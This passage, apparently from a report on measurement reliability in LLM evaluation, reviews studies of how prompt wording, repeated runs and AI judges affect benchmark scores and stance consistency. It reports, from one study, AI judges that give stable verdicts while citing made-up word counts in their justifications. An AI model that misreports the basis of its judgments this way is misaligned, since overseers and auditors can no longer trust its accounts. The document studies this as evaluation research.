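Both columns describe the same answers, so the difference must come from the scores. Five of the ten prompts were strategies for getting better ideas. One told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. No prompt asked for more ideas. The prompts therefore changed originality a lot but hardly changed the number of ideas, which depended mostly on the model. GPT 5.1 listed more than 150 ideas on average, and Gemini 3 Pro listed about 14.

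Averaging explains part of the gap in the last row. A typical answer contained nearly 50 ideas, and its originality score is the mean of their scores, so much of the chance variation cancels out before the analysis begins. The count is a single number per answer, so its chance variation isn't reduced in this way.

The 36 percent is a poor guide to how much paraphrasing matters, because most of the prompt variance came from strategies that asked for something different. Four of the prompts made only minor changes to the baseline (synonyms, a formatting rule, a different order, typing errors), and their originality scores were similar to the baseline's. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task and answer format constant, among other conditions, and an instruction to be bold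 and weird arguably changes the task. The strategies resemble the different system prompts an organization could choose, while the minor changes are closer to the ways its customers' wording varies.

The paper gives a 95 percent interval of 35.8 to 37.1 percent for the prompt share. The interval is narrow because the researchers resampled only the runs within each combination of model and prompt. It shows how precisely they measured the share for these ten prompts, but not how much the share would change with ten different prompts.

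If the aim is to pick the most original model, the models are the object of measurement, and one answer from each gives an Eρ² of 41 / (41 + 12 + 11) = 0.64. A hundred runs of one prompt would raise it only to 0.77, because repeating a prompt doesn't reduce the interaction between model and prompt. One run of each of the ten prompts would raise it to 0.95. Grok 4.1, for example, ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt but fell as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was first or second with all ten. The 0.95 would still apply only to plastic bottles, another instance of Brennan's "problem of one", although Haase and colleagues cite earlier research in which the choice of object made little difference to the scores.

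### Rewording test questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether models change their answers when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, used an AI model to write five paraphrases of each, and gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 models. They always recorded the most probable answer, so none of the variation came from random sampling. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of the questions. This figure depends on the number of paraphrases, since each additional wording is another chance for the answer to change.

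The relationship between consistency and accuracy differed with model size. Among smaller models, with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), those that changed their answers least tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. The weakest may have repeated one answer whatever the question. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

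Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores but hardly changed their ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In that study, a single type of change to the input altered the ranking of six open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 63 percent of cases.

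Both results can be true. Six models form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbors changes the ranking but leaves tau at 0.87. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and 28 of those could swap with tau still at 0.9. The procedures also differed. Lunardi and colleagues drew a random wording for each question, repeated this 1,000 times and used the median score, which reduces the effect of any single paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues made the same change to every question at once, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt, so a model that handles quotation marks badly gets a lower overall score.

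The changes fall into four groups, and models reacted very differently to each. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors, split or merged words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
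| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers were correct into one part due to the question and another due to changes in its form. The part due to form was about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Because each version of a question was run only once, this part also includes any variation between runs, so they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

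Wording can account for a large share of the variance even when a model rarely changes its answer. Suppose a strong model gets 95 of 100 questions right in every wording and the other 5 right half the time. The total variance is 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.024, and wording accounts for 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 of it, or 51 percent. Suppose a weaker model always gets 50 right, always gets 40 wrong and gets the other 10 right half the time. It has twice as many unstable questions, but its wording share is only 10 percent, because the difference between the questions it always gets right and those it always gets wrong adds so much variance. Romanou and colleagues give a related explanation for the high wording share on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They say many models now have about the same knowledge of the material, so the remaining differences between them come from how well they handle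 changes in form.

### Repeated runs and temperature zero

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) kept the wording constant and ran everything 30 times. It compared 12 models on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets. It also compared ten strategies on one small model, such as writing out the reasoning first or searching through many partial solutions. Repeats explained 0.6 percent of the variance in scores in the comparison of models and 1.2 percent in the comparison of strategies. Tasks, models or strategies, questions and their combinations explained most of the rest, but about a quarter (26.7 and 24.8 percent) remained unexplained.

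The 1 percent measures only whether one entire run scored better than another, so individual answers can still change often between runs. If a model wavers on 20 of 100 questions, it will get roughly half of those right in every run, and its overall score will barely move. The variance between runs is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 for single answers but only 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005 for the overall score, if the questions vary independently. The analysis has no separate term for a question whose answer changes from run to run, so such changes probably fall in the unexplained quarter, which matters more to a customer who asks a single question.

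Even total scores varied enough between runs to change which strategy ranked first. On a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77 percent of paired runs, so comparing one run of each would have ranked them wrongly nearly a quarter of the time.

The same team ran several strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 to test whether a temperature of zero removes the variation. The scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more, which suggests that the model's random sampling was not the main cause. The experiment does not identify the cause, because some strategies call the model many times or include random steps of their own, and the model runs on a commercial service whose batching can change its output. An assistant that answers in one call may vary less.

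Romanou and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, and it still lost 6.5 points to typing errors and similar changes.

An AI agent given a long task can produce a completely different product each time it runs. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), by Tran, Nashold and colleagues, agents build web applications from written descriptions, and another AI agent clicks through each application to see what works. To separate the variance caused by building from the variance caused by scoring, the researchers had three models build six applications five times each and scored every result once. They then scored one finished version of each application five times. Building accounted for 92.5 percent of the variance for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and 73.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scoring accounted for the rest.

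These shares are slightly too high. They match the ratio of the squared standard errors in the paper, but the variance between new applications already includes some scoring noise, because those applications were scored too. Subtracting that noise gives about 92, 91 and 64 percent, assuming scoring was equally noisy for all applications.

The six finished applications built by Gemini that the researchers rescored averaged 37.6 percent, with a standard error of 1.0 points. Newly built ones averaged 19.4 percent. Someone who built each application once and scored it many times would have obtained a precise figure nearly double the model's typical result.

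### Opinion and policy questions

Most of these tasks have right answers or measurable quality. An organization's position is more like a stance on an issue, so the most comparable experiments are those on political opinions. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used grammatical rules to reword 239 statements on policy questions, such as whether event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. They had four small open-weight models rate agreement with the statements from 1 to 7, with 30 runs per wording.

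One rewrite moves part of the sentence to the front, as in "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request." The next table compares this rewrite with the original wording. The first three columns list the variance components for each wording, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Issue | Wording | Run | Issue share | Standard error of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
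| Gemma 3 4B | 2.29 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.29 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 74% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 61% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 68% | 0.48 |

Across all four models and all four rewrites that keep the meaning, the issue accounts for 61 to 91 percent of the variance, wording for 7 to 29 percent and repeated runs for 2 to 10 percent. The models took different positions on different issues, and rephrasing changed those positions more than random variation between runs did. Rewrites that reverse the meaning, for instance by adding "not", caused more problems, because the models often failed to reverse their stance.

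Qwen3 14B gives steadier answers than Gemma 3 4B but has a lower coefficient. A single answer from Qwen3 14B is typically about half as far from its average stance as a Gemma 3 4B answer is from Gemma's average, yet Qwen3 14B's issue share is lower. Its flip rate also needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues counted a flip only when the model took a clear position on both versions of a statement. The larger models flipped less often, but Qwen3 14B took a clear position only 40 to 56 percent of the time.

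Their method follows *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), which warns against ignoring the run noise left in averages over a few runs. With 30 runs, ignoring it causes only a tiny error here. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, instead calculates the run component directly from the model's probabilities for each possible answer, without repeated calls.

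The run component is small partly because the models could reply only with a digit. Free text leaves more room for variation. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) describes a test with loaded questions, which assume that a German political party holds a certain view. A model might correct the assumption, go along with it or avoid the question. Each model answered every question three times, and the type of response varied for 39 percent of questions with a GPT model, 62 percent with Mistral and 77 percent with Llama.

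In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 disputed questions, most of them about international politics. They asked each question directly in three paraphrases. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and question (19 percent), at least one paraphrase produced a different stance from the others. Eight of the nine models changed stance on the Kashmir dispute between India and Pakistan, but none did on whether women should have equal rights. Each model answered each paraphrase only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so some of these changes may have been due to chance.

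The researchers then added arguments for one or both sides, reversed the question or translated it. Only 118 of the 216 stances stayed the same through all these changes, and the language of the prompt had the largest effect. Whether the other 98 count as unreliable depends on the universe of admissible observations. A company that serves customers in Greek and Turkish should want the same answer in both languages. But if a customer presents a new argument, a change in the answer might be reasonable.

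Some apparent changes in a model's stance come from how researchers elicit it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares three methods of asking models about politicians' social media posts. Models refused to answer only when they had to choose from fixed options, and with every method some answers missed the post's central claim, so disagreement between methods did not always mean an unstable stance. In other cases, the format itself seems to matter. Lin's 2026 review, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites moral judgments that shifted when researchers replaced the label "Case 1" with "(A)".

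### Why the shares differ

| Experiment | What the score measures | Wording | Runs | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Average originality of the ideas | 36% | 11% | Model 41%, model × prompt 12% |
| Haase and colleagues, fluency | Number of ideas | 4% | 34% | Model 51%, model × prompt 11% |
| Romanou and colleagues, open-weight models | Right or wrong | About 50%, including runs | Not separated | Question, about 50% |
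| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | Right or wrong | Over 25%, including runs | Not separated | Question, under 75% |
| Potatmitis and colleagues, 12 models | Success on each question | Not varied | 0.6% for whole runs | Unexplained 27%, the rest mostly tasks, models and questions |
| Tran and colleagues | Share of features that work | Not varied | 74% to 93% | Scoring |
| Huang and colleagues, same meaning | Agreement from 1 to 7 | 7% to 29% | 2% to 10% | Issue, 61% to 91% |

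Each source's share of the variance depends on what else the researchers varied. Runs account for most of the variance in Vibe Code Bench because scoring was the only other source in the comparison. In the creativity experiment, differences between the 12 models account for 41 percent of the total variance in originality and 51 percent in fluency, but an organization that has already chosen its model doesn't face that variation. If it is excluded and the model × prompt interaction is added to the prompt effect, prompts account for 82 percent of the remaining variance in originality and runs for 18 percent. For fluency, prompts account for 31 percent and runs for 69 percent. These are averages over the 12 models, so the split may differ for any one model.

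The range of wordings matters just as much. Huang and colleagues made one grammatical change at a time, Romanou and colleagues included damaged text, and the strongest prompts in the creativity experiment gave new instructions. With changes this varied, it is not surprising that the estimates for wording differ. The opinion experiment is the best match for an organization's position because its object of measurement is the issue and it keeps the meaning constant. However, its models are small, and each estimate is based on only two wordings per issue.

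### Stronger models and sensitivity to wording

One objection to this work is that the problem will disappear as models improve. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that once a model masters a task, its answers stop depending on how the question is presented. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that combined paraphrases, numbers of worked examples, random noise and temperatures. They called a model robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in robustness.

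Part of this relationship is automatic, since a model that is always right must also be consistent. The researchers therefore calculated how much agreement would arise if errors fell at random. On film reviews, where the models only had to recognize whether the writer liked the film, accuracy was 95 to 97 percent. With random errors, all 24 answers would have matched on 33 to 54 percent of reviews, but they actually matched on 81 to 94 percent. The models' errors were concentrated on a few difficult reviews.

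Other experiments give the argument some support. In the Qatar University study by Alali and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its stance between paraphrases on only one of the 24 questions, while the much smaller Mistral 7B did so on 11. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing barely reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

The objection is still too strong, because between 6 and 19 percent of those same easy film reviews got at least one different answer. At that rate, an assistant answering questions about forty policies would give answers that depended on the customer's wording for about two to eight of them. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model were within a point of each other in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was robust on 78 percent of them and the smaller on 56 percent. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 with its reasoning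 set to minimal lost more accuracy to paraphrases than any open-weight model did.

The argument fits opinion questions least well, because they have no correct answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* found that larger models were no more consistent in their stances than smaller ones, except in the DeepSeek family, but it compared only models small enough to run locally. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, larger models were steadier partly because their answers moved toward neutral.

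For an organization, the argument is most convincing where a written policy settles the question and the assistant can find it, because accuracy against that policy should then bring consistency. Where the policy is vague or doesn't cover the question, the assistant has no right answer to learn. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have since been superseded, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, so the remaining sensitivity of the newest commercial systems needs to be measured separately.

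### From laboratory wordings to real users

Most of the wordings in these experiments are not what customers write. AI models produced the paraphrases for Lunardi and colleagues and for Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues suspect that such paraphrases may be easier for a model than the original because they standardize the language. Real messages can also have several faults at once. When the Brittlebench team combined two changes in the questions given to one small model, its accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45 percent, far more than with either change alone.

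Users also reveal things about themselves, and *ConsistencyAI* (2025) measures whether models give the same facts to people from different demographic groups. Average consistency ranged from 0.82 for a question about American housing costs to 0.92 for the most stable topic, and tended to be lower on politically contested subjects. A test that only rewords the question would miss these differences between groups. Most of the experiments also use single questions without an organization's system prompt, its documents or an earlier conversation, any of which could make answers more or less consistent.

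A harder problem is that the researchers don't know how often customers use each wording. They generally give every version equal weight, but the variance component for wording depends on how often each is used. Suppose one phrasing turns a yes (1) into a no (0). The resulting variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if half of all customers use that phrasing, but only about 0.01 if one in a hundred does. Drawing the test wordings from real customers' messages would show which case applies, but only until the model or the customers change.

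## Experiments that vary the judge scoring the answers

In many of these experiments the model could reply only with a letter or a digit, which a program can score, but customers get paragraphs. If an assistant writes that an opened kettle can be returned "in most cases, subject to inspection", someone has to decide whether that is a 6 or an 8 on the scale from no to yes. People are slow and expensive when a study produces thousands of answers, so testers often use another language model to score them, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge.

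The judge affects every reliability figure. A judge that is generous about everything raises all scores equally, which is easy to correct. A judge whose strictness varies by topic is harder to correct for. For example, it might treat "subject to inspection" as nearly a refusal but treat similar conditions in warranty answers as formalities.

The invented assistant had only one judge, so its issue variance of 4.00 includes any such habit. Suppose adding a second judge showed that 0.50 of this variance came from how the first judge read particular issues. The signal would then be 3.50, and Eρ² for one answer would fall from 0.66 to 3.50 / 6.03 = 0.58, even though the assistant's answers had not changed.

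### How much judges disagree

Dan Song, Won-Chan Lee and Hong Jiao compared AI judges with human ones in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Thirty students at US colleges each wrote two stories and two email replies in Chinese. Two human raters from the AP Chinese exam and seven AI models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models, now out of date, ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1 and included two versions of Gemini and one of Claude.

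With two raters and two tasks of each type, Eρ² was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the AI models. The models differed less than the humans in overall strictness, but they were less reliable because they disagreed more about which students had done better on which task. This interaction between student, rater and task, which also includes any chance variation, was 0.31 for stories and 0.40 for emails, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the human raters.

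The next table gives the coefficients for one rater and one task.

| What the score should predict | Human, stories | Human, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater's score for the same task | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Another rater's score for a different task of that type | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The first row shows the usual inter-rater reliability, by which emails look more reliable than stories. The order reverses in the second row because students' performance varied more between emails than between stories, and an analysis of a single task counts that variation as signal. Anyone who reports inter-rater agreement should therefore also collect scores on at least two tasks.

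The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI judges. The two humans had experience with this exam, whereas the seven models included weak ones. The figure of 0.71 is what to expect from two such models picked at random, and the best two might have done better. Song, Lee and Jiao also tried mixed panels, and one human with two models gave more reliable scores than three models did. For emails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one human and one model lowered reliability, because a simple average then gave the models two-thirds of the weight. Keeping half of the weight on the human score would avoid this.

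The AI judges in Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* were newer and had a simpler task. They decided whether responses to 36 risky prompts were safe. The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark published by the nonprofit MLCommons, which also funded the study. Four models answered the prompts, giving 141 responses after three refusals were excluded. Three judges assessed every response eight times under each of five wordings of the judging instructions.

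| Source | Share of the variance of the average safety score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Response, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording of instructions × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording of instructions alone | under 0.5% |
| Everything else | about 6% |

The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73 percent of the variance. About 94 percent of the responses were clearly safe, and the disagreement was concentrated in the few borderline ones. Wording had almost no effect common to all judges, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4 percent of the variance, so a new wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient.

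These shares apply to the benchmark's overall score. Chance variation between runs was large for single responses but nearly disappeared in the average over 141 of them, so the table is a poor guide for checking one answer. Three judges are very few for estimating a variance, so Messing repeated the analysis without each judge in turn. The judge-related share stayed between 68 and 83 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one odd judge. Testers would still need responses that people have already labeled to determine which judge is right.

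Averaging scores over several judges reduces the effect of their disagreement. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many scores. Using all five wordings, three judges and eight runs would require 120 times as many scores as the basic design and reduce the error by only a further 5 percent.

### Error bars that leave out the judge

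The usual standard error for a benchmark score is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. It shrinks as testers add items, but the error from a judge's leniency doesn't. In the safety data and in a study of political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those that included variation across judges and wordings, so the correct error bars would be roughly two to three times as wide.

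Scoring more answers with a single judge can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the average across judges. Messing took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one, and had three AI judges score them under five wordings. He then calculated 95 percent intervals from one judge and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average of all fifteen combinations. These intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78 percent of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's own average. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and wordings contained it at least 95 percent of the time.

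This test uses the panel's own average as the target, so it cannot show that the panel is right. The human votes provide a separate check. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, a single judge picked the same winner as the voter in 67.0 percent of matches, and the panel average did so in 72.5 percent. When the judges chose between the two answers instead, using the panel raised agreement only from 68.3 to 69.6 percent.

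Developers can also exploit a single judge by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing calculated the expected gain from testing 27 versions, as happened with Llama 4, in points on Elo, the rating system Chatbot Arena borrowed from chess. At the number of votes a model typically has at launch, luck would add about 10 points under human voting, 41 under a single AI judge with one wording, and 7 under the panel. Extra votes average out luck in the matches, but not the single judge's preferences.

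The results were very different on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where an answer key replaces the judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance of the average score, and all the wording terms together accounted for 2.7 percent. Romanou and colleagues attributed about half of the variance to changes in form, in a study that included MMLU. The two figures measure different things, because Messing's 2.7 percent is for an average over 200 questions, in which effects specific to one question largely cancel out, and his wordings all kept the answer format. He excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the wording share to 70 percent.

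On MMLU, it is therefore better to add questions first. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation based on a D study. Once all 200 questions were in use, spreading additional calls across several wordings cut the error to about half that of asking each question once in one wording. A team can't know in advance whether its own test resembles the safety data or MMLU, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in practice.

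### The single-judge ceiling

With only one judge, no number of questions can raise reliability above a certain limit. Atul Anand derives and measures this limit in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. The AI system, s, is the object of measurement, and the facets are items (i), judges (j) and runs (r). With n for the number of each, the relative error variance is:

**σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢ × nⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢ × nⱼ × nᵣ)**

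The first term is present because some systems do better on some questions, and the second because some judges favor some systems. The third is specific to one combination of system, item and judge, and the last is variation between runs. Now set nⱼ to 1 and let the number of items grow without limit. Every term with nᵢ in the denominator goes to zero, and only σ²(sj) is left:

**Eρ² → σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]**

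This follows from the ordinary D-study formulas, as Anand acknowledges. His contribution was to measure where the ceiling is. He tested 42 systems (14 models in three prompt configurations each) on questions from three public benchmarks and a set of his own. Nine AI judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

For MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.600. The disagreement between judges about particular systems was two-thirds as large as the real differences between systems. But three of the nine judges were included only for the experiment: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. With just the six current judges, the disagreement fell to a quarter of the real differences, and the ceiling rose to 0.798.

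The second figure is the fairer one for anyone choosing judges today. It is just below 0.8, the conventional threshold for acceptable reliability, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so a single current judge might be good enough even on MT-Bench. On the other three question sets, the ceilings were between 0.83 and 0.93. There is always a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges count as acceptable, so a published reliability figure is hard to interpret without a list of those judges.

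Adding judges raises the limit because the average of two judges has half the interaction variance. With the original nine-judge panel and unlimited MT-Bench questions, two judges would reach 0.75 and three would reach 0.82. With only thirty questions, Anand calculates that 25 judges would be needed to reach 0.8. The number is so high because thirty questions leave enough error that, based on his variance components, even an unlimited number of judges would reach only about 0.82.

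The additional judges also have to be different models. The duplicate judge and the original differed only 1.4 to 5.0 percent as much as distinct current models did. Among five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them.

The same algebra applies when the objects of measurement are policy issues. If a company scores its assistant with only one judge, adding paraphrases and runs will not reduce the issue × judge variance, no matter how many it adds.

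### Changing what the judge has to do

Better instructions can raise the limit on reliability more cheaply than extra judges can. Anand rescored the MT-Bench questions using the benchmark's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for math, reasoning and coding. He compared the two sets of instructions on the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges.

| Method | Judges in the analysis | Single-judge ceiling |
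|---|---|---|
| General 0–5 scale, MT-Bench questions | All nine | 0.600 |
| General 0–5 scale, MT-Bench questions | Six current models | 0.798 |
| General 0–5 scale, matched comparison | Eight | 0.623 |
| MT-Bench's own instructions, matched comparison | Eight | 0.798 |
| Choice between two answers, separate experiment | Four | 0.986 |

The value 0.798 appears twice by coincidence. In the matched comparison, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with thirty questions fell from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per call.

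In the experiment behind the last row, judges saw a system's answer beside one from a fixed comparison model, GPT-4o mini, and picked the better one instead of giving marks. The judges hardly disagreed about which systems won more often. The experiment was small, with 11 systems in the final analysis, and the 95 percent interval for the ceiling is 0.934 to 1.000. The systems also differed a lot in quality, which makes any ranking more reliable. When Anand left out the oldest models, the ceiling was still at least 0.954.

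Pairwise comparison, however, is sensitive to the order of the answers. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the published comparisons that Anand collected, so a new model could appear better just because its answers came first. The bias differed between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. Testers have to show judges each pair in both orders and average the results.

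Even with that correction, a pairwise test shows only which of two assistants gives better answers, and both could misstate the refund policy. To determine whether an answer matches the policy, the judge has to compare the two.

When a task does need a numerical rating, the choice of scale also affects the scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) crossed ten recent models with four rating scales and three levels of detail in the instructions. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average rating of how toxic sentences were by as much as 0.93 points on a seven-point range. Most of the shift came from the scale that ran from −3 to 3, probably because the judges took zero to mean "neutral" instead of moderately toxic. Instructions that explained each point of the scale reduced the problem, and a small set of sentences with human ratings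 is enough to detect it.

### When repeating the judgment proves too little

Anand sent every request three times to measure the variation between runs, but the service that passed his requests to the models stored the first response and returned it again instead of rerunning the judge. As a result, 99.8 percent of the repeats were identical, character for character, and the run component came out as zero, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. He noticed the problem only because he had recorded the identifier that comes with each response, and anyone who measures repeatability should do the same.

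Real repeats can still give a misleading picture. In Kishore's simulated ratings of learners' requests, runs of a single combination of model and wording agreed at about .93, while Eρ² was only .74. The components behind the two figures, in squared rating points, were:

- differences between the learners' requests: 1.089
- request × wording: 0.052
- request × model: 0.154
- request × wording × model: 0.072
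- runs: 0.108

The five variance components add up to 1.475. When the same combination of model and wording is repeated, the first four count as signal, which gives a reliability of 1.367 / 1.475 = .93. Eρ² counts only the first as signal, which gives 1.089 / 1.475 = .74. Φ was lower still, at .67, because it also counts differences in strictness between models and between wordings as error. Average ratings ranged from 2.41 to 2.97 depending on the model. Detecting the gap between .93 and the lower values requires at least a second model and a second wording to score the same answers.

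A judge can also give the same verdict each time but for different reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models write performance reviews and career statements for fictional employees and then judge whether the texts followed their instructions. Each judge assessed all 320 texts 90 times at temperature zero and had to justify every yes or no. The verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time. To measure the stability of the reasons, Shergadwala grouped similar justifications and took the share of runs in the largest group. When the question was whether a review had at most 200 words, that share was 19 percent.

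The judges were making up word counts. One run might give 185 words and another 192, but the verdict stayed the same because both counts were below the 200-word limit. Such errors would be more likely to change the verdict on a text close to the limit. Shergadwala recommends leaving counting, format checks and exact matches to ordinary code and using AI judges only for questions of meaning.

Low scores on those questions of meaning are less worrying. The reasons for calling a career statement "action-oriented" had a stability of 35 percent, mainly because the judges quoted different words from it, and several of those words may be equally good evidence. But the word counts can't all be right, so a company that stored such justifications as an audit record would be keeping invented numbers. It could discover this by reading a sample of justifications from repeated runs, but not from the verdicts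 alone.

### Errors that judges share

If all the judges have the same bias, adding more of them makes the score more reliable without making it more accurate. Kishore built a length bias of this kind into his simulation. The average of the twelve combinations of model and wording correlated at .88 with the average human rating, and the two averages were almost equal. The AI ratings varied more between requests than the human ones did (a variance of 1.089 compared with 0.871), which looks like more signal, but part of the excess was due to length.

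To find the bias, Kishore subtracted the human rating of each text from the AI rating and checked whether the difference grew with length. Testers who find such a bias can tell the judges to ignore length, calibrate the scores on texts that people have rated, or adjust for length in the analysis. They then need to repeat all the checks, because the new instructions might introduce another bias.

Length also seems to matter in Anand's real judgments. On the public benchmarks, it explained 13 to 17 percent of the differences between systems. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more complete, but only a comparison with human ratings, like Kishore's, can show how much. On Anand's own questions, many of which set explicit limits on format or length, length and score were practically uncorrelated.

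Anand also compared AI judges with three experts who had rated summaries of news articles. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised Eρ² from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving before the panel reached its full size.

In a study of school lessons, larger panels often made the ratings worse. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 models transcripts of math lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Part of that gap may exist because the observers watched videos while the models read only transcripts.

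The comparison with student learning is harder to explain away. Models that agreed more closely with the observers were no better, and often worse, at identifying the teachers whose students learned more. Hardy and Kim then tried two kinds of panel, one that gave more weight to models that knew more about teaching and one that counted only unanimous ratings. Both often made the match with learning worse, as happens when averaging removes the models' individual errors and leaves the error they share.

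The paper also applies generalizability theory to the errors, the squared differences between the ratings and the learning estimates. The choice of model explained 7 percent of the variation in these errors and the choice of prompt 2 percent. When combinations of these choices are included, the paper estimates that a better model or prompt could reliably fix about 15 percent. Larger shares came from specific combinations, such as how a particular model rated a particular aspect of a particular lesson (19 percent).

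Hardy and Kim attribute much of the misalignment to the models' shared training data. The percentages alone don't establish this, since a combination that involves a particular model is by definition not shared by all of them. The models' tendency to err in the same direction on the same lesson is better evidence. The learning estimates are also noisy and cover a whole year, whereas a transcript covers part of one lesson.

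In general, testers can check the scores by comparing them with an outcome that no judge influenced. For an assistant that answers refund questions, they could look at whether customers who followed its answers got their refunds.

### Checking the judge against known answers

A reliability coefficient can reflect the set of answers more than the judge that scored them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated this with 210 short science answers, each with a ten-point checklist. The answers were assembled from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable.

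Zhu calculated KR-20, the version of coefficient alpha for yes-or-no scores. It was 0.5223 for the AI judge, which would normally look poor. But it was 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a judge that made no errors would have had almost the same value. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were about equally complete to 0.68 when they varied widely in completeness.

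The near match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge tended to make several errors on the same answer, which raised it back up.

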